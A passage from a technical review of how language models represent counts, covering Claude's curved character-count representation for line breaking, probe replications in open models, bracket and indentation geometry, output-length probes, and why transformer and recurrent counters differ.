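Some of these late features also reduce the probability of long tokens in general. This helps if the model's prediction of the next word is wrong, since any word that follows on the same line has to be short enough to fit. Some also respond to tokens that have no width, such as a marker that capitalizes the next word. The marker has to stay next to its word, so the model must already compute at the marker whether the word fits.

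To find out how the features combine the number of characters remaining, $i$, with the length of the next token, $j$, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations at about 90% of the model's depth for each value of $i$ and for each value of $j$. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved.

If both sets were straight lines, the number of characters remaining, $i$, could be the horizontal coordinate and the token length, $j$, the vertical one. With 8 characters remaining, a space and "tin" would be at $(8, 4)$ and a space and "aluminum" at $(8, 9)$. The word is too long when $j > i$, so the diagonal $j = i$ separates the words that fit from the words that don't. The paper gives the condition for a line break as $i - j \ge 0$, but the sign seems to be reversed. In the model's activations, the boundary is a plane in three dimensions instead of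 a diagonal line.

If both lengths pointed in the same direction, their sum would be $i + j$, and the model couldn't distinguish a 4-character token with 8 characters remaining from an 8-character token with 4 remaining. Opposite directions would be enough for this decision, because the sum would be $i - j$, but perpendicular directions also preserve both numbers, which later layers might need.

When Gurnee and colleagues used this plane to predict line breaks in real text, it reached an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen place where the line should break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen place where it shouldn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from the model predicting the wrong next word.

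An AUC of 0.91 is less impressive when the event is rare. On an 80-character line, only about one token in 18 comes just before a line break, so a classifier with this score could still produce many false alarms. The result also only shows that the plane separates the two cases fairly well. A stronger test would be to move activations across the plane and check whether the prediction changes.

Comparing lengths in this way works best when one next word is much more likely than the others. Suppose the model gives "aluminum" a probability of 60% and "tin" 40%, and only "tin" fits on the line. An ideal mechanism would move the 60% to the line break and leave "tin" at 40%, but Claude doesn't seem to do this. Gurnee and colleagues found that its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

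The count remains useful after the line break. Another family of features responds to how many characters were left when the line ended. If eight were left, the next word must have at least eight letters, because a shorter word and its space would have fit. The next word could therefore be "aluminum", which has exactly eight letters, but not "tin".

### Strings that disrupt the count

If the heads measure length from the last line break, a string that draws their attention elsewhere should disturb the measurement. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such strings by examining the counting heads on other kinds of text. In the output of Git, a program that tracks changes to files, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@". Git uses this string to mark the start of a changed section, so it may make sense to start counting there rather than at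 the line break.

Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the lines, made the heads attend to the inserted string as well as to the line break. The model also became worse at predicting a line break.

To check whether any odd string would have the same effect, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same positions. Half of the sequences repeated one character, which made no clear difference. Most insertions moderately reduced the probability of a line break from 0.79 in the original prompt, but the line break usually remained the top prediction. Only a few sequences disrupted the prediction substantially, including "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|" and a pair of backticks. Most of these appear in code or serve as separators. The more the counting heads attended to a sequence, the more it tended to affect the prediction.

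The lower probability of a line break makes sense if the count restarts at a string inserted in the last line, because that line would then seem shorter and "aluminum" would seem to fit. If the count restarted only in an earlier line, the line width would seem smaller, and a break should become more likely.

Another explanation is that these strings make the text look like code, which often doesn't have a fixed line width. The correlation with attention doesn't rule this out, since a string typical of code might both divert the heads' attention and make the model process the text as code. Blocking the counting heads from attending to the inserted string could distinguish the two explanations. If the line break became likely again, diverted attention would be the better explanation.

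A second experiment does suggest that the model measures from the inserted string. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about which of two texts was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one text could change the answer, whatever the order of the options. But when the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text. We would expect this if the model ignored everything before "@@".

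### The gaps in the circuit

It is still unclear how the model combines the widths of several lines. The two complete lines in the "aluminum" prompt have 49 and 47 characters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model might use the longest line so far or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. The last line has 42 characters, so the longest line would leave room for 7 more and a simple average for 6. "Aluminum" is too long for either, so we can't tell from this prompt which one the model uses. A six-letter word, which needs 7 characters with its space, would fit if the model used the longest line but not if it used the average. The same question arises for documents whose line width changes partway through, which Gurnee and colleagues don't examine.

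The analysis of the final decision also doesn't fully account for words of several tokens, because it uses the length of the next token. A tokenizer might split "aluminum" into "alum" and "inum", for example. With 8 characters remaining, a space and "alum" would fit, but the whole word wouldn't. To break the line in time, the model needs the length of the whole word before writing any of it. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues believe that the plane is only part of the mechanism.

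The paper also doesn't study how the model handles uncertainty about its count. The early estimate is too imprecise for the "aluminum" decision. Later layers improve it, but the paper doesn't report how precise the final comparison is. It also doesn't explain how the model chooses when several likely words have different lengths, or how the model treats special cases such as links and footnote commands, which can take up more characters in the source text than on the printed page.

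## Do other models and other quantities show the same curves?

Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat the line-breaking experiments on the same model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech looked for the same character count in models that anyone can download. T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked whether each model predicted a line break wherever the wrapped text had one.

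The GPT-2 models predicted only 12.3% to 19.7% of the line breaks. The Gemma-2 models predicted 71.1% to 78.1%, the Gemma-3 models 63.9% to 75.1%, and the Qwen3 models, except the smallest, 60.7% to 67.8%. The largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7%, while a Pythia model with 410 million predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the amount of fixed-width text in the training data matters more than size. That is plausible, but GPT-2 and Pythia also use different positional encodings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The score also covers only the places where a line should break, so a model that predicted line breaks too often would still score well.

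T-Tech then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. The table shows the layer where the probe fit best. It also shows the share of variance that three principal components capture among that layer's average vectors, one for each count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
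| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

A model can have a readable count and still predict line breaks poorly. The count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicts far fewer breaks. A linear probe can also fit poorly when the count is present. If the counts were evenly spaced around a full circle, a linear probe on the two coordinates would reach an $R^2$ of at most $6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$, even though every count would have its own position.

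The other models most resemble Claude in their sparse features. T-Tech ranked features by how strongly their average activity varied with the count, and many of the top ones were hill-shaped, meaning they respond mainly to one stretch of the line. One feature in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. In both models, the peaks of the top 20 features are spread over almost the whole line, and the features together reproduce most of the curve. GPT-2's features are less regular and respond more to the two ends of the line.

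### What a single line width can't show

The open models' best layers come later than Claude's, never among the first two, and their curves need about three dimensions instead of six. Both differences may be due to the text, because T-Tech wrapped every document at the same width.

When text is wrapped at a fixed width of 150 characters, a token 100 characters into a line always has about 50 left. A probe trained to read the character count can therefore succeed by reading the remaining length instead. Claude computes the remaining length after the character count and represents it mostly in two dimensions, so a probe that relied on it would be most accurate in later layers and would find a simpler curve. It is unknown whether this happened in the open models, but wrapping the text at several widths, as the Claude study did, would separate the two quantities.

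T-Tech also measured how far the curve turns in the plane of its first two principal components. In Llama it turns by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or nearly 290 degrees over a line. In the stronger models, a fitted circle repeats about every 155 characters, close to the line width. The method itself may produce this match. If vectors become steadily less similar with distance, the first component tends to look like half a cosine wave across the measured range, and the second like a full wave. Plotted against each other, they turn through as much as 270 degrees, however long the range is. GPT-2 rarely predicts the line breaks, but its curve also turns by about 270 degrees, though much less steadily.

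T-Tech didn't change the count inside any of these models, and describes the probe results as correlational. The reproduction shows that ordered, curved representations of line position are common in open models, but not that these models use them to decide where to break lines.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied four ordered quantities other than characters in a line: bracket depth, Python indentation, positions in a table, and the magnitude of numbers (roughly, how many digits they have). For each quantity, they averaged the activations at each value and counted the components needed to capture 90% of the variance.

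| Quantity | Values | Best probe result on new data | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0–8 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar attribute the pattern to where the information comes from. They argue that a model can read bracket depth and table column from the current token, and that these quantities have clean one-dimensional representations from the start. For indentation and table row, attention heads must build the representation by gathering information across positions, and it takes more dimensions. Numeric magnitude depends on meaning and has no clear curve.

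Bracket depth is difficult to track because it depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one. In "((", the same character occurs at depth 1 and then at depth 2, so a model has to look back to tell the two apart. A table column likewise depends on how many separators came before it in the row. Indentation might be more local than either, since many tokenizers turn a run of spaces into a single token.

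The bracket results suggest that the models represent little more than whether any bracket is open. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vector for depth 0 points in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One component can therefore capture most of the variance without putting the depths in order. The probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data, and Bassi and Tomar warn that the probes may have learned shortcuts based on particular bracket characters.

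Character counts seem to conflict with this, because a model must gather them across positions, yet they form a smooth, ordered curve in Claude. Part of the conflict is over the word "one-dimensional". By the measure in the table, Claude's six-dimensional curve would belong with the quantities that take several dimensions, as Bassi and Tomar would predict for something gathered across positions. But the curve is also clean, so gathering a quantity across positions doesn't by itself make the representation messy.

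The number of values could explain the extra dimensions just as well. Claude has to distinguish 150 character counts. With only six indentation levels, the average vectors span at most five dimensions, and a model can separate them without any ripples.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head's query weights change the pattern of distances between the average vectors, with 0 meaning no change. The highest score for indentation was 0.803 in Qwen and 0.331 in the Gemma models. Qwen's strongest heads for indentation kept the levels in order, as Claude's boundary heads do with character counts, but its heads for numeric magnitude scrambled the order. The measure covers only the queries, so it can't show whether these heads compare two quantities, as the boundary heads do.

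Swapping components along the three main directions between tokens with different values greatly reduced the probes' accuracy, while swapping components along random directions had almost no effect. This is weak evidence that the models use the main directions, because Bassi and Tomar chose them for separating the values, so swapping along them was bound to make the probes less accurate. They note that they didn't test whether the swaps change the models' predictions.

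### How long the model's own output is

Models also have to keep track of how many tokens they have written and how many are still to come, for instance when a user asks for a summary of a certain length.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained small neural networks on models' activations to predict how many tokens the models had written so far while summarizing sentences. The output of the second layer's attention usually gave the best predictions, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.99. This task is easier than counting characters, because each output token adds exactly one to the count, which equals the token's position minus the length of the prompt. Because the networks were nonlinear, their success doesn't show whether the count lies on a line or a curve.

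Moon and colleagues also changed the activations, multiplying the ten units that best predicted the step by a constant. In one example from Llama-2-13B, a factor of −10 lengthened a summary from 7 words to 19, and a factor of 10 shortened it to 6. Scaling the ten least informative units had no effect. A model that compares the length so far with a target would behave this way, since inflating its estimate of the length so far should make it stop sooner. But in newer models, whose attention heads share keys and values, the same change didn't reliably affect length until Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the models.

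Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used linear probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens were still to come. One probe read the activations at every token. Another read only the activations at the end of the prompt, predicted the total length, and subtracted one for each token generated. The table shows the average error in tokens for Llama 3.1-8B.

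| Task | Same guess everywhere | Estimate at the prompt, then subtract | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from 0 up to $n$ | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Count from $n$ down to 0 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| School maths problems | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Trivia questions | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The two counting tasks have answers of the same length, and the prompt states $n$ in both, but the probe's error is several times larger when the model counts up. At the end of the prompt, the next number the model has to write is $n$ if it is counting down and 0 if it is counting up. The probe for counting down can therefore read the number the model is about to write, without finding a separate estimate of length. Probes trained on these two tasks never beat the constant guess on ordinary text.

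On ordinary text, the remaining length is a forecast, because nothing has yet fixed when the answer will end. The probes can pick up changes in this forecast. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" while solving a maths problem, the estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens, though Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe might simply have learned to react to that word. They also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24. The average answer, originally 227 tokens long, then ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the amount added. They didn't try random directions for comparison, so it is unclear how much the effect depends on this particular direction. They also didn't examine the shape of the representation, so neither study of output length shows whether it forms a curve like Claude's.

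### How a correct count can fail to reach the answer

To answer "How many?", a model has to turn its internal count into a number word. The output layer has a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary and, apart from normalization, scores the token by $u_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation. Suppose the correct answer is "10", the rival is "8", and a late feed-forward part adds the vector $m$ to the residual stream. The lead of the correct answer is then

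$$(u_{10} - u_8) \cdot (h + m) = (u_{10} - u_8) \cdot h + (u_{10} - u_8) \cdot m .$$

The count can fail to reach the answer in two ways. It may lie in directions that $u_{10} - u_8$ doesn't pick up, so that a probe can read it but it has no effect until another layer moves it into directions that do. Or the correct answer may already score higher, and $m$ may add enough to the score for "8" to reverse the order. Researchers can check for this with the logit lens, which applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which token scores highest.

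*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* argues that models can represent a count accurately and still output the wrong number. When asked how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14, while two larger Qwen models answer correctly. Linear probes recover the number of repeats almost perfectly even in the models that fail. The paper traces the wrong answers to feed-forward layers about 85% to 93% of the way through the models.

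The evidence that a late feed-forward part overwrites a correct count is strongest for Llama-3.2-3B. For a list of ten, the logit lens shows "10" before this part and "14" after it. Replacing the part's output with its average over prompts with ten different words gave the right answer for lists of 8, 9 and 11, and an answer off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15. Separating the words with commas corrected the answer for ten. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the logit lens shows "12" before the responsible part for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so for a list of ten that part replaces one wrong answer with another. Removing it left the answer for ten at 8 and changed the answer for eight from 8 to 7.

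The probes may have been decoding the length of the prompt rather than a count of apples. The prompts differed only in the number of repeats, and each repeat was one token, so prompt length determined the count. A model could represent that length without representing its relevance to the question. Adding varying amounts of unrelated text to the prompts would make it impossible to infer the count from length alone.

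A similar mismatch occurs when models count letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on how often a letter occurs in a word, using equal numbers of words with answers 1, 2 and 3. The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. So some of the information seems to get lost between the word and the answer.

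Datta and colleagues also find that the last layers suppress the correct count. In Qwen, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 percentage points. But they measured this only on questions the model got wrong, as the probability of its answer minus that of the correct one. On those questions the difference has to be positive by the final layer, and it can grow just because the model settles on an answer. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the correct count was more probable than the model's answer in earlier layers.

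The probes also had an easier task than the model. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probe for "i" only had to read one fact about a word's spelling, while the model had to pick out the requested letter and then count it. If the probe for "i" worked equally well when the question was about "t", it would be reading the spelling rather than an answer the model had computed.

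### Is there one general counter?

Models can count some kinds of items more accurately than others, although a model with a single counter should count ten cities as well as ten chemicals. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested this with lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, names, phone numbers and emojis, separated by vertical bars and without duplicates. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was 41 percentage points more accurate on its best category than on its worst. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

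The smaller gaps could be chance. The reported figures are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests about 80 lists per category. If the true accuracy were 50% in all six categories, the best and worst would differ by about 14 points on average with 80 lists each. The gaps for o3 and Claude are too large to explain this way. Better models had larger gaps, which Ríos-García and colleagues find surprising, but a model that gets most lists wrong in every category has little room for a gap.

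Putting tags around every item left the gaps for o3 and Claude almost unchanged, so the gaps probably don't come from trouble finding the boundaries between items. In another test, each category had the same number of tokens, and all four models had gaps of more than 25 points. That result is harder to interpret because the lists of short items contained more items than the lists of long ones.

These results are evidence against a counter that works equally well for every kind of item, but a model could still have one shared counter with unreliable inputs. If chemical names produced a weaker signal for "one more item" than cities did, the same counter would give a less accurate total for them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from separate counters.

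Evidence from inside the models is mixed on whether different tasks share counting machinery. Moon and colleagues found that units identified during summarization also affected length in translation and story writing, which suggests some sharing. Bassi and Tomar found no attention head that was among the 20 strongest rearrangers for all of their tasks, and the few sparse features shared between tasks mostly marked the value zero, such as the first row or no indentation. In Claude, even the current character count and the width of a finished line rely on partly different heads. Transplanting the model's internal count from a list of cities to a list of chemicals would be a more direct test, because a shared counter should continue from the transplanted number.

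### Testing a line against a circle or a helix

Researchers often identify these shapes by looking at plots of the principal components. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, replace this visual judgement with a statistical comparison. They apply it to two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B, but the method would work for counts too.

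Each candidate shape is a recipe that turns a value $v$ into a short list of numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{line: } & (v) \\
\text{circle: } & (\cos\omega v,\ \sin\omega v) \\
\text{helix: } & (v,\ \cos\omega v,\ \sin\omega v) \\
\text{ribbon: } & (v,\ \cos\omega v,\ \sin\omega v,\ v\cos\omega v,\ v\sin\omega v)
\end{aligned}$$

The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. Another candidate, the torus, combines two circles with different periods. The method assumes that the activations are a stretched and rotated copy of one of these shapes, plus noise.

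Choosing the shape with the smallest error wouldn't work, because a helix can imitate a line by shrinking its circular part to nothing, so it always fits at least as well. Kumar and colleagues instead calculate the evidence for each shape $k$, which is the probability of the activations $z$ averaged over all the weights $W$ that could map the shape into activation space:

$$Z_k = \int p(z \mid W, k)\, p(W)\, dW .$$

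A flexible shape spreads its probability over many possible arrangements, so it scores worse than a simple one unless fitting the data requires the extra flexibility. Kumar and colleagues accept a shape if the logarithm of its evidence exceeds that of a plain cubic curve by at least 5, which means the data are at least about 150 times as probable under that shape as under the cubic. The ribbon had the most evidence in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons, the torus in 230, the circle in four, the helix in two, and the line in none.

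This doesn't prove that the true shape is a ribbon, because the method can only rank the shapes on its list. With thousands of data points, a slight departure from a perfect helix is enough for a more flexible related shape to rank higher. To test character counts, the list would need to include curves with several superimposed waves, like the ones that produce ringing, and a smooth curve of no particular form for comparison.

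To test whether a shape belongs to the quantity under study, Kumar and colleagues also remove the directions of related quantities and check how the evidence for the shape changes. In 81% of 1,330 cases the evidence didn't increase, and they classify those shapes as inherited from the related quantities. For example, the last digit of a product depends entirely on the last digits of the two factors, so its circle may just be inherited from the factors' circles. They then test whether the model uses the shape by replacing the values along its directions with their average or with values from another problem. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test.

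For the character count, the related quantities would include the remaining length and the line width. If all the text is wrapped at one width, removing the remaining length would remove the character count too, so this test also needs text wrapped at several widths.

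## Why do transformer counts differ from the one-dimensional counters of recurrent networks?

Trained recurrent networks usually carry a count from token to token and represent it along something close to a line. Small transformers recompute their counts, as Claude mostly does, and Claude's character count lies on a rippled curve. These two differences probably have separate causes. Whether a network carries or recomputes a count depends mainly on which earlier results it can access. The shape of the representation depends more on how many values the network has to distinguish and how it uses them later.

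### What each network can reach

In a recurrent network, the state at one token feeds directly into the state at the next, within the same layer. Chang and Bisk explain that in a transformer, a token can build on its predecessors' results only at the next layer, so carrying a count from token to token would take one layer per token.

Transformers have no recurrent link between positions, which explains why they don't carry a count step by step, but not why they recompute it at each position. They could also combine partial sums in an associative scan. But recomputing a plain count is simpler, because it needs only one evenly attending head and a beginning token. A recurrent network can't recompute its count because it can't look back at earlier tokens.

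A recurrent network must also fit everything it will need later into one vector, and a running count is a compact summary of what it has read. A transformer keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens, so it gains less from summarizing them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looked for such a summary in a transformer that read sequences with brackets planted in them. If the transformer had compressed the brackets into the number still open, that number would explain most of the variance in its activations. It explained at most 42%, while the complete series of brackets so far explained about 97%.

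The 97% is less informative than it looks, because the network computes its activations from those brackets, so almost any network would score highly. The 42% shows that this transformer kept much more than a count. Training a recurrent network on the same sequences would test whether a bottleneck produces a purer count.

### Keeping 150 counts apart

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line can't separate enough counts. Each extra character moves the vector along the line by the same step, which must be large enough to distinguish 41 from 42 despite noise. With 150 counts, some vectors must then be much longer than others, which causes problems in a transformer. Normalization also removes differences in length, leaving only each vector's direction. A straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so 150 counts spread evenly over that range would be about 1.2 degrees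 apart.

The directions of equally spaced points on a line can't even be 1.2 degrees apart everywhere, because they crowd together towards the ends of the line. The arrangement with the largest minimum gap spans only 90 degrees, and its gaps shrink from 0.77 degrees in the middle to 0.39 degrees at the ends.

But normalization rescales the whole residual stream, and the count is only a small part of that. If the rest of the vector is much longer than the part that holds the count, rescaling shortens all the steps by nearly the same factor and the line stays almost straight. The 180-degree limit then hardly matters, and the count is limited instead by how much of the vector's total length can be used for it.

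Curves also have an advantage under this limit. The table compares several ways to arrange 150 counts when no count's vector may be longer than 1. Each curve consists of equally strong sine and cosine waves, as in the Fourier model of ringing, and its last count lies next to its first.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
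| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Circle plus a wave twice as fast | 4 | 0.066 |
| The same plus a wave three times as fast | 6 | 0.090 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

In six dimensions, neighbouring counts are nearly seven times as far apart as on the line. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, a typical error of 5 characters on this curve would be about 34 characters on the line. Claude's curve is less regular than this one, so the factor of seven is only a rough guide.

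A circle with many turns would also separate neighbouring counts, but counts one full turn apart would land on the same point. Adding slower waves prevents this, much as the hour hand of a clock distinguishes two times at which the minute hand is in the same place. A rippled curve, which combines several waves, therefore gives better resolution.

If resolution is the reason for the extra dimensions, a quantity with fewer values should need fewer of them. Gurnee and colleagues found that two dimensions capture most of the variance for the number of characters remaining in the line, and they explain this by the smaller set of values they considered, all below 40. But the number of values can't be all that matters, because the position vectors in the smallest GPT-2 cover 1,024 positions and lie mostly in three dimensions. The precision a model needs may matter as much as the number of values.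 GPT-2 probably has little need to tell position 700 from 701, whereas a single character can decide whether "aluminum" fits on the line.

### Comparing two counts inside an attention head

The other argument concerns the boundary heads, which compare the character count with the line width. An attention score is a product of a query and a key. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the query and key weights could only scale and shift them, so for a given count the score would rise or fall steadily with the width. The score would always be highest for either the widest line or the narrowest one, when it should be highest for a line slightly wider than the current count.

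On a circle, the head can do this by rotating one of the two vectors. If each character corresponds to an angle $\omega$ and the head rotates by an angle $\varphi$, the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega(a - b) + \varphi\big),$$

which is highest when $b = a + \varphi/\omega$. The preferred difference is the same for every line width, as in Claude's boundary heads.

The need for a peak doesn't by itself call for a circle, let alone a rippled curve. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, including one that they credit to Barcelo and colleagues (2024). In an equivalent form, the key for the value $k$ is $(k, k^2)$ and the query for the value $i$ is $(2i, -1)$. The score is then

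$$2ik - k^2 = i^2 - (i - k)^2 ,$$

which is highest when $k = i$. The next table compares the three methods for a count of 45 and a head that should prefer a width of 50. The circle uses 1.2 degrees per character.

| Line width | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two one-dimensional counts | 1,800 | 2,250 | 2,700 | 4,500 |
| Rotation on a circle | 0.978 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.5 |
| Keys $(k, k^2)$, query $(100, -1)$ | 2,400 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 0 |

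The keys $(k, k^2)$ lie on a parabola, so this method still needs a curve, but the curve needs no ripples. The queries $(2i, -1)$ lie on a straight line, so the comparison requires only one of the two quantities to be curved, while in Claude both are. Ripples can still help by making the peak sharper. Adding the two faster waves from the earlier table to the circle lowers the score at a width of 40 or 60 from 0.978 to 0.90, so the head can separate nearby widths without larger scores.

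A practical drawback of the parabola is that its longest vectors are thousands of times as long as its shortest. If normalization gave every key the same length, the score would be highest for the shortest line. Learned vectors of similar length, such as those on a circle, avoid this problem.

Normalization can also produce the curvature. The layer-norm hash, described by Yang and colleagues, stores a value $k$ as the vector $(k, 1, -k, -1)$ and then normalizes it. This moves the values from a straight line onto an arc, where the dot product of two vectors is highest when their values are equal. Yao and colleagues' construction for bracket depth works similarly. A transformer could therefore keep its count on a straight line in the residual stream and bend it only in the normalization before an attention head.

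This method makes it possible to compare counts, but it distinguishes large counts poorly. The score for comparing 50 with 51 is less than one ten-millionth below the score for comparing 50 with itself. Replacing the 1 in $(k, 1)$ with 75 raises the difference to only about 0.00004. Yang and colleagues note that the smallest gap shrinks as sequences get longer, so softmax attention retrieves the wrong information more often.

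A transformer can avoid comparing the numbers inside an attention score. A head that always attends to the last line break could copy the line width to the current token. If the width and the character count then lay along the same direction with opposite signs, their sum would be the remaining length, and a single neuron could compare that with a threshold. This method would not need curved representations. Claude does something similar near the end of the model, where it combines the remaining length and the length of the next token by addition, and both are only moderately curved. The comparison argument therefore explains why Claude's boundary heads need curved inputs, but not why the model uses such heads.

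### Why a recurrent counter can stay on a line

An LSTM that counts brackets compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other as it reads, so it then only has to check whether the result is zero. Grant and colleagues' GRUs likewise count up during the demonstrations and down during the responses. Neither network has to multiply two counts, and a fixed threshold is easy to apply to a one-dimensional value.

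A line also suits the way recurrent networks update their state. On a line, each new item requires the same step whether the count is 5 or 50, so the network can add a fixed amount. On a circle, the direction of the step depends on the current count, so the network would have to rotate its state instead of adding a fixed amount.

Resolution also matters less for an LSTM, because it doesn't normalize its cell state, which can keep growing, and because most tasks in these studies require the network to distinguish a count of zero from one but not 99 from 100.

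The line-position cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in a network trained on *War and Peace* is the closest recurrent counterpart to Claude's character count. The lines in that text were all about the same length, so the network could learn a fixed threshold and didn't need to compare its count with a varying width. Even if widths varied, a recurrent network could store the width at the start of a line and count down from there.

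A recurrent network that must output an exact count has to distinguish it from neighboring counts. In Chang and Bisk's task, the network outputs the running count after every token. Simple RNNs and LSTMs with one layer performed perfectly on counts of up to 100, twice the largest count in training. We can't tell from their accuracy whether they store the count on a line, and a network with many units could easily use more dimensions.

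### Differences in size, range and task

The clearest examples of one-dimensional counters come from small networks trained on a single task, while the rippled character count comes from a large language model trained on ordinary text. Differences in size and training could therefore explain part of the apparent difference between recurrent networks and transformers.

Grant and colleagues remove much of this problem by training small transformers and recurrent networks on the same task. Their experiments are good evidence that the design affects whether a network carries its count. They are weaker evidence about the count's shape, because the transformers didn't pass along a running count to compare with that of the recurrent networks.

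The range in those experiments was also too small to require a curve. The task used counts from 1 to 20, and on a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts would be 0.105 apart. That is slightly more than the 0.090 between neighbouring counts when 150 of them lie on the six-dimensional curve. A transformer that stored these 20 counts would therefore gain little from ripples, and there is no reason to expect a recurrent network to develop them on this task either.

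Transformers can also use one-dimensional quantities, so it is not a general rule that recurrent networks use lines and transformers use curves. In the bracket networks, scaled depth is a single number. In Claude, each counting head in the first layer writes its output nearly along a line, and the curve appears only when several heads add their outputs.

Larger transformers may also differ from small ones in what they store. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe recovered the running count at every depth tested. The researchers then shifted the part of the activations that holds the count, at every item in the list and from the middle layers onwards. In three models, a shift equivalent to one item moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. In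 the other three, shifting the count didn't change the answer.

Some large transformers therefore build up count information at the items and read it from there before they answer. In the small transformers of Grant and colleagues, by contrast, replacing a response token's stored vector had almost no effect on later tokens. The large models' answers moved by less than the full shift, which suggests that these models also use other information or that the shift changed only part of the stored count. For lists longer than the models could count reliably, the effect dropped to 0.1 or less. The experiment doesn't show whether each item's count was computed from the count at the previous item or recomputed from the earlier items.

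### A recurrent network that normalizes its output

State-space models (SSMs) help to separate these explanations. They are recurrent networks that researchers designed to train in parallel, and Mamba is the best-known example. An SSM has the same-layer link of an LSTM, but it also normalizes its results and usually stacks several layers, like a transformer. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write one layer as

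$$h_t = A(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + B(x_t), \qquad z_t = \phi(h_t, x_t).$$

The gate $A$ sets how much of each entry of the old state to keep, and $B$ is the amount to add. The function $\phi$ mixes and normalizes the result before the next layer reads it. No tanh or similar function acts on the old state, so the update is linear, and the hardware can combine many steps at once instead of computing them one at a time.

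With $A = 1$ and $B = +1$ or $-1$, the state is an accumulator, like an LSTM cell with its gates fully open. Sarrof and colleagues prove that SSMs can use such accumulators to handle Dyck-1, the shuffle languages and strings such as $a^n b^n c^n$. They also give a two-layer construction for brackets of several types nested to a limited depth. The first layer records the depth of each bracket, and the second stores the latest open bracket at each depth. Yao and colleagues give a similar construction for transformers, but the SSM carries the depth and bracket types forward in its state, while the transformer retrieves both by attending to earlier positions.

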